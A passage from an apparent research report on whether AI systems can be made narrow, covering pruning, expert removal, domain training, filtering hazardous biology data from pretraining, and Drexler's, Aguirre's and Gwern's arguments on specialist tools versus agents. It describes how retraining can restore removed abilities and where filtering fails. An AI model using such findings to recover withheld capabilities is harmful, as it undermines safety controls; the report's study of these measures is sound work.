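Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Chess engines and AlphaFold did not need broad training either, since their developers trained them from scratch on one subject.

The "broad" training data covered only five closely related tasks, four of which were components of the fifth. The result suggests that a programming model may need to learn some logic and English first, but gives no reason to think it needs Roman history. A narrow subject can also contain its own easy lessons. Chess games, for instance, include positions where one side can take an undefended queen as well as positions that would challenge a grandmaster.

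Later experiments suggest that easy lessons can help a great deal even when they come from the same task. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that a transformer needed about a million samples to learn a parity directly, but only about 200 with a curriculum of lessons ordered from easy to hard. A developer who knows which simple skills a task requires could therefore teach them without training on much else. Developers rarely have a full list of those skills for real tasks, though, and a very broad collection of text probably includes many of the right lessons by accident.

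A good order of lessons is not always enough. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a 20-stage curriculum for learning parities in 20-bit strings, with one more bit allowed to vary at each stage. Models that had to answer immediately did steadily worse as the parities grew longer, while models that could write a growing number of intermediate steps stayed almost perfect throughout. Like the second hidden layer, the written steps let the model build on earlier results.

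Real language models also tend to learn simple skills before the skills that combine them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. One combined task was turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming the "-ing" ending and writing in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one component, and in 3 before both. This supports the idea that skills build on one another, but the study did not remove the simple skills from the training data, so it cannot show that the models needed them to learn the combined ones.

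### Pruning and distillation

If a network has to learn broadly, a developer could still try to make it narrow afterwards. One method is pruning, which removes parts of the trained network, such as individual neurons. Developers usually retrain the remaining network to repair the damage. The alternative is distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one's outputs, as Stockfish's developers did with Leela. These outputs contain more information than a list of right answers. For the next word of a program, the large network might give one option a probability of 70 per cent and another 25 per cent, which teaches the small network that the second was also reasonable.

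To decide what to prune, Michaud and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time and measured the effect on the task they wanted to keep:

score = | average loss with the neuron − average loss without it |

If the loss is 0.20 with every neuron in place, 0.21 without neuron A and 0.90 without neuron B, then A's score is 0.01 and B's is 0.70, so A is removed first.

The researchers pruned parity networks that had learned two separate families of tasks, each with three short parities and their combination. They wanted to keep one combined task and remove the other. Pruning quickly damaged performance on the first, although 1,000 steps of retraining could often restore it. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived.

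The unwanted task often survived as well. Some neurons mattered to both families, and a little retraining could partly restore the unwanted task even after the heaviest pruning that the wanted one could withstand. The amount of overlap varied a lot between networks that differed only in size and random starting parameters. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping unrelated skills in separate neurons.

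The researchers then added such a reward. They trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty on its parameters:

R = Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's parameters)

where Σ adds up the results for all neurons. Two parameters of 3 and 4 cost √(9 + 16), or 5, if they belong to the same neuron, but 3 + 4, or 7, if they belong to different ones. The penalty therefore favours concentrating a skill in a few neurons and shrinking the rest towards zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more heavily, and they could no longer recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

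### Handwritten digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues next compared ways of making small networks for more natural tasks. They began with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised 98.7 per cent of handwritten digits in a standard test. The narrow task was to recognise only even digits, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed less data to reach this accuracy than distillation or training from scratch. Only heavy pruning reached it consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

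For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python programs. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. They also trained new networks from scratch, some on Python alone and some by distillation from a larger Llama model. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models made much better predictions than either kind of new network.

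Pruning random parts of Llama did more damage at first than pruning the parts that scored as least relevant to Python, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, the selectively pruned model returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one reached 1.301. One interpretation is that Llama's knowledge of Python is spread throughout the network rather than held in a separate set of neurons.

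The scores may also have been poor. Testing every part of Llama would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the scores from a single calculation. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true effects for neurons. The researchers also pruned entries in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and there the correlation was only 0.05, so the selective method's choices were almost random. However, *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) independently supports the broader finding. In that study, differences between pruning methods disappeared in larger models once the researchers adjusted the remaining parameters.

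The comparison also leaves out Llama's original training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted the original training in *Small LLMs*, a study of general-purpose rather than narrow models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. With one pruning method, the result averaged 66.3 per cent on eight tests, compared with 59.9 per cent for a model of the same design trained from scratch on the 50 billion tokens. A third model, trained from scratch on all 250 billion, scored 67.5 per cent. Methods that removed individual parameters usually kept a small lead over models trained on all 250 billion tokens, but pruning's advantage nearly vanished when the researchers removed about 80 per cent of the model. Pruning is therefore worthwhile mainly for someone who already has a large model.

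A more serious gap is that Michaud and colleagues tested the digit and Python models only on their narrow tasks. The experiments show how to make a small model that is good at Python, but not whether that model loses its other abilities. The pruned Llama models might still have known a fair amount about unrelated subjects such as cooking.

### Removing experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which may make skills easier to separate. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If different subjects use different experts, a developer can delete the experts that a narrow model does not need.

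In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), Dong, Peng and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer. For each of three subjects, they found the 128 experts in each layer that the model relied on most. They then removed the experts that appeared on one subject's list but not the others.

| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
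|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal mainly hurt the intended subject, so DeepSeek-R1's skills are at least partly separate. But the model lost only 8 to 12 points in that subject and was still good at it. Most of what it needed for mathematics must have been in experts it also used for other subjects, or in parts of the network that every token passes through.

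Keeping one skill and discarding the rest has worked better. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, removed half the experts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b without retraining. Its average translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three-quarters of the experts removed and brief retraining, it scored 0.902.

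Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, also measured performance outside the chosen skill. After losing half its experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 89.6 per cent of the problems in one programming test, up from 89.0, but its score on another fell from 77.2 to 72.8. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, rose from 5.2 to 12.0 on general text but barely changed on code. This is direct evidence that a developer can make a general-purpose language model's abilities more uneven by removing parts of it. However, it is hard to judge the change in general ability from perplexity alone, and the model did not become better at programming.

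In Jha's experiments, Qwen solved only 31.1 per cent of the problems in the first test after losing a random half of its experts. This does not contradict the Llama result, because Jha did not retrain the randomly pruned models. The randomly pruned Qwen predicted code better than the original, with a perplexity of 4.82 against 5.38, even though it solved far fewer problems. Michaud and colleagues measured success by loss, which is another form of perplexity, so the recovered loss of their pruned Llama models does not prove that those models could write working programs.

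Jha also tried keeping the experts most specific to programming, judged by how much more the model used them for code than for general text. The resulting model solved 20.1 per cent of the problems, even fewer than with random removal. Jha's explanation is that this method removed experts that every subject, including programming, needs for basic work such as handling syntax and formatting.

Removed abilities can also return. When Jha kept only a quarter of Qwen's experts, its perplexity on general text rose to 30.9. Retraining the pruned model for under three hours on fewer than 2,000 of the original model's answers, mostly about programming, lowered that to 9.4. Developers who prune a model for safety would have to check whether someone else could restore what they had removed.

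Some researchers instead separate skills while the model is training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that stores what a model learns from chosen types of data in separate modules, which developers can later remove. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as never training on the data, and the separation improved as the models grew. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar method that confined knowledge of biology to designated parameters. This knowledge was harder to restore through deliberate retraining than with older methods, which try to erase knowledge after training.

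### Separate circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end their paper with two possible accounts of why general models are competent. The first is that a model may have learned a large collection of circuits, each a group of connected parts that carries out a particular calculation. Developers should then be able, in principle, to transfer only the circuits for one task to a smaller model. The subject-specific experts in DeepSeek-R1 fit this account, as do the translation models that still translated well after half their experts were removed.

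The other possibility is that a model's competence comes from a single algorithm that it applies to every subject. Qwen fails without its shared experts, but this is weak evidence for such an algorithm because those experts may do only routine work with syntax. If the algorithm exists, a narrow model as strong as the general one would be hard to make, because the narrow model would need the same algorithm and could leave out little besides facts about other subjects.

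## Language models given uneven training text

Michaud and colleagues tried to narrow models that had already learned many subjects. Developers can also choose the text a model learns from in the first place. Adding text on one subject should make a model better at that subject, as chess games probably did for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and leaving the subject out should make the model worse at it. Experiments that vary the training text this way test the transfer claim directly, because they use models that read and write ordinary language and cover many subjects.

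Developers can also select training text by date rather than subject. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model that learned only from text written before 1931. That text contains nothing about the Second World War, but the model can still hold a conversation.

### BloombergGPT

The best-known attempt to train a language model heavily on one subject came from Bloomberg, the financial data company. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg collected 363 billion tokens of financial text (51 per cent) and 345 billion of general text (49 per cent), and trained the model on 569 billion of these tokens. Most of the financial text came from web pages. Bloomberg's own articles and analyses made up less than 1 per cent of the collection.

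Bloomberg designed BloombergGPT to achieve the best available results on financial tasks and competitive results on everything else, because its uses for language models were mostly financial but very varied. The model largely succeeded against others of its day. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) places it ahead of models of similar size on general tests, but behind two much larger ones.

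OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg described BloombergGPT. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared the two on financial tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The table also includes BLOOM, a general model more than three times the size of BloombergGPT, and models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, which combine the share of the right items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect F1 score is 100.

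| Task | BloombergGPT | BLOOM | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive | 51 | 50 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging opinion about a particular company or asset | 75 | 53 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodity prices | 82 | 77 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 56 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43 | 36 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

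BloombergGPT beat BLOOM on every task, once by 22 points, so training on financial text probably raised its financial skill. But GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. It led by 35 points at judging financial news and by 33 at answering questions that require calculations, such as working out the growth in a company's profits. BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names, where it scored 61. GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, also scored 61, so that lead may have had nothing to do with finance.

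The comparison was not controlled. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and suggest that GPT-4 may have scored higher because it was larger. A BloombergGPT as large as GPT-4 might have outscored it. The result shows only that training on financial text helped less than GPT-4's improvements combined.

The last column shows that in 2023, specialising in a task could still help where specialising in a subject did not. Models trained for a single task easily beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names. These models return only a label, which makes them much more like a chess engine than BloombergGPT is.

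### Medical models and the general models behind them

Medicine is a good field for testing whether specialising in a subject still helps. Developers usually make a medical model by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on selected material. Researchers can then compare the two models, and most of the difference between them is due to the medical training.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that nearly all the early medical language models it tested failed to improve consistently on their general counterparts. It also found that comparisons could overstate the benefit of medical training when they gave every model the same fixed prompt and didn't check whether differences were statistically significant.

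Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and scored each model by its average win rate against the others. On the tasks with checkable answers, medical training raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.321 to 0.378 in the 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.461 to 0.502 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Both gains are modest compared with the 0.140 difference between the small and large general models.

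For a stronger starting model, the gain from medical training depended on the type of task. Baichuan M3, a medical model built on a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 0.598 on the checkable tasks, slightly below the 0.603 of a general Qwen3 model of the same size. On open-ended tasks it scored 0.568, against 0.516 for the general model. The top scorers were both general models, Gemini 3 Pro on the checkable tasks and GPT-5.2 on the open-ended ones. Warner and colleagues expect that medical training would improve the best general models too, but they could not test this.

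For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 2,756 cases that patients and doctors had discussed online since 2023. They turned the doctors' advice into checklists, with points for correct statements and deductions for harmful ones. GPT-5.2, a general model, earned 39.2 per cent of the available points, and Baichuan M3, a medical model, earned 25.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers, which might have favoured other OpenAI models. Scores also varied widely among the general models, and Gemini 3 Pro earned 18.3 per cent, well below Baichuan M3.

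Among small models, good general training can matter more than medical training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that two medical models improved on their base models by about 17 and 20 per cent, but Qwen3-8B, which had no special medical training, had the highest average score. Medical fine-tuning can even make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about specialist terms. The study attributes this to the medical version relying too heavily on the parts of the network that respond to jargon, without having reorganised its underlying knowledge.

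One exception appears in *MEDSYN* (2026), which tests diagnosis from several kinds of evidence. Medical models averaged 64.1 per cent on its heart and lung cases, compared with 60.0 per cent for leading commercial models and 46.2 per cent for general models with ten times as many parameters as the medical ones. This was one group of cases out of eight specialties, so the result may partly reflect chance. Specialised training may also be unusually useful in this field, for example in linking the shape of a heart trace to its cause.

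Medical training often gives a model a modest advantage over its general counterpart, but the best general models have usually been better still. These studies predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and none of them covers law or programming. They also measured only medical skills, while a model's capability skew depends equally on what happens to its other skills. A medical model that improved by a few points in medicine and stayed as good at everything else would be only slightly more uneven than before.

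### Leaving out documents

Reducing a model's knowledge of one subject has worked much better than increasing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To produce a model that lacked knowledge of a hazardous area of biology, they removed documents on that area from some of the training data.

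The simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two technical terms from a list. It removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage, including many harmless ones. In a second version, a small network checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as safe, which reduced the share removed there to about 5 per cent.

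A program that always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the standard test of this knowledge, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four options. When measuring the loss, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer separately, without being shown the alternatives.

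| Test (per cent correct) | No filter | Term list throughout | Term list, with checking in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous subject, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous subject, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Academic subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced the model's accuracy to about the level of guessing when the model scored each answer separately. On multiple choice, filtering removed roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, since a model can rule out implausible options without knowing the subject.

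General ability hardly changed. The apparent improvement in the last column comes almost entirely from one test, guessing the final word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering makes a model better. O'Brien and colleagues found no net loss outside biology, but that finding does not cover ordinary biology, the subject closest to the one they removed.

The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable, which limits how much the experiment could show. All the models were the same size, so the experiment did not test whether filtering would work better or worse on a larger one.

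### Leaving out single words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical capabilities while keeping those in the neighbouring subject of biology. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

Removing whole documents is wasteful because medical information is scattered. In the collection Rathi and Radford used, only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens, and many contained just a few. When a classifier flagged a document as medical, on average only half of its tokens were. Rathi and Radford instead trained a small network to label each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. In one version, the language model could read the medical tokens but was never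 trained to predict them, and in the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

After this filtering, the largest models scored at about the level of guessing on two medical examinations. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not noticeably change in other sciences or the humanities. When asked medical questions in ordinary language, they were at most a tenth as likely as the unfiltered model to answer correctly. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Filtering whole documents affected the answers less.

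How much filtering out one subject harms a model's other abilities depends partly on how the developer defines that subject. Rathi and Radford counted virology and human physiology as medicine but left psychiatry and public health in the training data. Models trained without "medicine" under two different definitions would have different gaps.

To measure the effect of size, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

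slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

The slowdown is how many times as much training a filtered model needs to reach the same loss as an unfiltered one. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. Both figures grew with model size, because filtered models improve at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones as they get larger.

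The figure of 7,000 measures a reduction in computation, not how much worse the model is at medicine. Loss falls slowly as computation increases. If loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, an invented exponent of a typical size, cutting computation by a factor of 7,000 would raise the loss by a factor of 7,000^0.05, or about 1.56. The figure also appears to involve some extrapolation. Training text grew with model size, so the largest model needed roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest, and a 7,000-fold reduction lies outside that range.

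The trend might also reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn medicine from the few passages the filter misses. The results are encouraging for developers who want to filter the training text of today's leading models, but those models are far larger than any in the experiment, so filtering may not work as well on them.

Filtering has to start early to work well. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40 per cent of the way through training, it was about a tenth as effective. Later training on the missing subject can undo the filtering, but both studies found filtering harder to undo than methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

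### Missing facts and missing reasoning

A model can get a medical question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it cannot work out what the facts imply. Filtering medical text out of the training data mainly causes the first kind of failure, because the remaining text still teaches the model to follow an argument, compare options and find an answer in a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an open-book examination. They took 1,000 abstracts from papers on the hazardous subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question for each. Experts were meant to know the answer, and other people were meant to find it hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract, as the unfiltered model did, so they could use facts they lacked once someone supplied them.

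A model with a search tool could look up what its training left out, which matters for anyone who relies on filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model. They also suggest that companies that keep control of their models could leave sensitive knowledge out of them and let only trusted users connect them to a database that contains it.

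Answering a question that is easy with the page open mostly takes reading comprehension. The test does not show that a filtered model could work through a long problem in the missing subject as well as a model that had studied it. That might require habits of thought that people and models pick up from many worked cases, such as choosing which explanation to check first. Rathi and Radford did not test their models with the missing facts supplied, so their experiment does not show whether a filtered model could do this either.

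The medical comparisons offer some indirect evidence. Yan and colleagues found that 84 per cent of models did worse on cases that arose after their training data ended, and that giving the models relevant medical text recovered much of the loss, which suggests they lacked facts. But they also classified 35 to 48 per cent of errors as failures to fit medical knowledge to the particular patient. A model might know the usual treatment but overlook a reason why this patient should not have it, and more facts would not necessarily correct that mistake.

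Medical training also seems to add more knowledge than reasoning. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma scored 87.4 per cent on multiple-choice questions that depend on recall, among the best results. On two open-ended tasks, planning a patient's care and answering a series of linked questions, it scored about 82 and 88 per cent, whereas leading general models reached about 96. Those models were also much larger, which could explain part of the gap. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models could critically assess a medical article when given the full text, which makes stored knowledge less useful. Most of the medical models did no better than the general models they came from, and some did worse, though only one of the differences was statistically significant.

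Reasoning would be much harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Filtering has not reliably suppressed tendencies such as producing toxic language, which do not depend on precise facts. Reasoning is probably closer to these tendencies. Legal judgments, detective stories and repair manuals all contain reasoning, so a filter could not identify it from a list of technical terms, and removing every example would leave very little text.

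### Compared with a chess engine

These experiments made general-purpose language models more uneven, but in almost the opposite way to a chess engine such as Stockfish, which has one superhuman skill and no others. Rathi and Radford's filtered models are missing one subject, medicine, but keep nearly all their other skills, none of which rose far above its normal level as a result of the filtering.

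The models trained on extra text about one subject resemble a chess engine even less. BloombergGPT was better at finance than similar models and remained competent at general tasks, as Bloomberg intended. A larger or newer general model could usually match the advantage that the medical models gained from their extra text, whereas no general-purpose language model comes close to Stockfish at chess.

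In principle, a developer could filter out one subject after another until only the wanted skill remained. The two filtering studies removed one subject each, so they do not show how the losses from removing several would add up. Removing medicine alone slightly damaged biology, and the parity experiments suggest that a skill can be harder to learn without simpler skills that other data teach. A model trained only on the target subject would be much like KinGPT, the small network that learned only chess positions, and the developer would no longer be starting from a general-purpose model.

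Gaps in a language model's knowledge are also easier for a user to fill. Stockfish cannot read a medical article or answer questions about it, but a language model that has never learned medicine can still read one, and in the open-book test that was enough for it to answer questions about the article.

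## Proposals to build specialist systems instead of general ones, or ahead of them

None of these experiments gave a general-purpose language model one outstanding skill and few others. Several researchers nevertheless argue that developers should build specialist systems instead of general ones, or before them. Eric Drexler and Anthony Aguirre argue this mainly for safety reasons, while Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues do so for performance reasons.

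### Superintelligence as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, as a large set of services. One might translate documents and another might design aircraft. Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the end point comprehensive AI services. Other writers on superintelligence have often pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals and keeps rewriting itself.

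The most important service is developing new services. AI research consists of many separate tasks, and AI can take them over one at a time, each time speeding up the rest. Progress could become extremely fast even if no system modified itself. When a customer needed something new, the development services would build a system for it. Together, the services would have general intelligence, though each did a limited job. Separating development from use would also help with safety, because developers can test a product at length if it doesn't change between upgrades.

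Drexler's main example is translation, which is broader than chess because a translator can draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. But the task is limited, since it ends once the system has translated the text it was given. Training that rewards quality and efficiency would push the system to use its computation on that text.

Drexler's proposal therefore requires limiting a system's job rather than its knowledge, and it does not depend on the transfer claim. A model that knew a great deal about everything could still work as a translator, as long as nothing in its training or use led it to do something else. Drexler did not think this made AI safe, because services could help criminals or help someone build the kind of agent he hoped to make unnecessary.

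### What Drexler changed in 2023

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early language model. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he went back through the report section by section. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general technology was translating, summarising, writing code, answering medical questions and searching the internet.

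This weakened two of his arguments. In 2019 he had thought that one general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because it would have to combine so many functions. Language models showed that one network could combine them, which he thought seriously weakened the argument but did not refute it. He also concluded that developers might reach general agents more directly than he had expected, and that they would probably build them even though services made them less valuable.

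He thought the rest had held up well. Learning and acting were still separate, since a model could learn an enormous amount from text without doing anything. Developers were using language models to write training data for other language models, so AI was speeding up AI research without any model rewriting itself. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than an equally capable group of agents with limited tasks. He even found some support in the surprise itself, because generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can fit a general model to a particular role with further training, or just with instructions.

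Drexler also saw a new danger in language models. Because they learn to imitate people, including people with terrible aims, they could act out the behaviour he feared without having goals of their own. He expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI.

One of his reassurances is now out of date. He hoped that models would learn so much from text that they would need less reinforcement learning in broad, lifelike environments, which he considered more dangerous than training on particular tasks. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, although much of it is on particular subjects such as mathematics and programming.

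In Drexler's revised scheme, a system is specialised mostly by the role it is given. GPT-4 can still answer chemistry questions when its job is to translate a novel, so its users depend on instructions, permissions and monitoring to keep it to that job. AlphaFold, by contrast, can output only molecular structures.

### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the most capable general agents from being built. Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre calls systems that stop short of this combination "Tool AI", and gives several examples in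 the chapter *Engineering the future*.

| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| An "oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre considers the first three the least worrying. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would take a lot of effort to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but is not dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

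AlphaGo is in the table only because of the possibility claim. AlphaFold serves a different purpose, because Aguirre would enforce the limits mainly by capping the computation used to train and run AI. He estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, so a cap aimed at superintelligence would not affect systems like it. The cap might well rule out the general models that now lead in mathematics.

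In the chapter's footnotes, Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He also suggests a compromise in which a developer spends half of a fixed computing budget on broad pretraining and the other half on a narrow range of tasks. He expects the resulting system to be superhuman at those tasks and to have nearly human general ability.

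That is a mild version of the transfer claim, and it is more plausible than a language model as narrow as a chess engine. Developers have already done something similar by training models heavily in mathematics and programming after broad pretraining. But those models are still competent at almost everything else, so any limit on generality would have to come mainly from the cap on pretraining.

### Specialising for performance

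Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, begin by denying that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but any good engine beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had objected to this line of argument, saying that a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Even if both sides are right about brains, that doesn't settle whether specialist AI works better.

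One argument for specialists starts with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If a sequence begins 1, 1, 1 and every continuation is equally likely, predicting another 1 is no better than predicting 0. A method can therefore do well only by suiting some problems more than others. The theorem is true, but the average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern at all. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, and the theorem does not prevent one system from being the best at both mathematics and programming.

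Proponents also argue that a system with limited resources does better if it devotes them to one task. This advantage shrinks as the tasks overlap more. Suppose that each of five tasks needs 80 units of training on skills they all share and 4 units on its own skills. A specialist in one task needs 84 units, and a generalist in all five needs 100. If the tasks shared no skills, the generalist would need 420. Training on several tasks can also hurt performance when they require conflicting changes to the same parameters, which researchers call negative transfer.

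AlphaFold is their main example. They predict that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it developed separate internal parts for the two jobs. They see mixture-of-experts models as a step in that direction. The prediction is reasonable for proteins, where language models still do badly by themselves. But in contest mathematics, general models overtook DeepMind's specialists, evidently because the tasks overlapped enough to outweigh the disadvantage of breadth.

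AI researchers often cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that methods that make good use of more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but say it does not affect their argument, because a protein model will still benefit from training on proteins alone, even though its developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build it. AlphaFold 3, for example, dropped much of its predecessor's built-in geometry but remained a specialist.

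The goal they propose, though, is a system that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, much as Chollet would. Such a system would be an extremely general learner, even if each skill it learned was narrow. AlphaZero had the same division on a small scale, since it used one training method to produce three separate networks.

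They doubt that language models will get there, because small errors build up as a model writes one token after another. LeCun has expressed this as

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. With one error per 1,000 tokens on average, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake is about 0.005 per cent. The formula treats every error as fatal, however, and models can find and correct their mistakes. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked for 11 days, largely by itself, and wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, which passed the proof checker.

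### Who frames the problem

Every specialist success cited in these proposals required people to first turn a question into a task with fixed inputs, fixed outputs and a measure of success. In biology, defining the task and collecting the data took decades. For many important questions, most of the difficulty is in finding the right task, and a specialist system can't help with that.

Aguirre argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so AI developers should give them powerful tools instead of replacing them. He admits that cures would take longer to arrive, and calls this a real drawback. But he thinks waiting for AGI until someone can make it safe is better than risking a disaster that humanity cannot undo.

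Drexler answers that AI can frame problems too, since developing new services is itself a service. This is now easy to believe, because language models have written StarCraft bots and Claude built a correction for hurricane forecasts from a scientist's brief instructions. But in both cases the developer was a general-purpose model, so relying on this answer means giving up on replacing general systems with specialists.

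### Work that crosses fields

Many valuable jobs do not stay within one field. Aguirre gives the example of driving, which looks like a narrow task. Fairly small AI systems can drive reasonably well, but to be reliable enough for public roads, they also have to handle rare situations that require broad knowledge of the world.

All three proposals offer the same solution of combining specialists. Aguirre describes systems made of AI components and ordinary software, arranged so that people can follow what passes between them. Only the combination would be both general and highly capable, and people would control it. Combining specialists should work well when engineers can say in advance what each part needs from the others. For instance, a rainfall model can pass its forecast to a flood model every six hours.

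Other work changes direction as it proceeds. Nobody could have listed beforehand which branches of mathematics Claude would need for its result on the Riemann hypothesis. Something then has to decide which specialist to consult, put the question in the right form and make sense of the answer. Drexler expected in 2023 that the most versatile services would do this, by interpreting what people want and directing other models. A service with those abilities is a general-purpose system, though it might still count as a tool by Aguirre's definition if it were less capable than the specialists it directed, or if people made the decisions.

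### Tools that become agents

The best-known economic objection comes from the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern argues that agents, which act, will displace tools, which give a person information or advice, because agents are more useful and also become more intelligent.

The first part of the argument is about speed. If a person's checks take up a share h of the time needed for each decision, then even an infinitely fast program can speed up the process by at most

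1 / h

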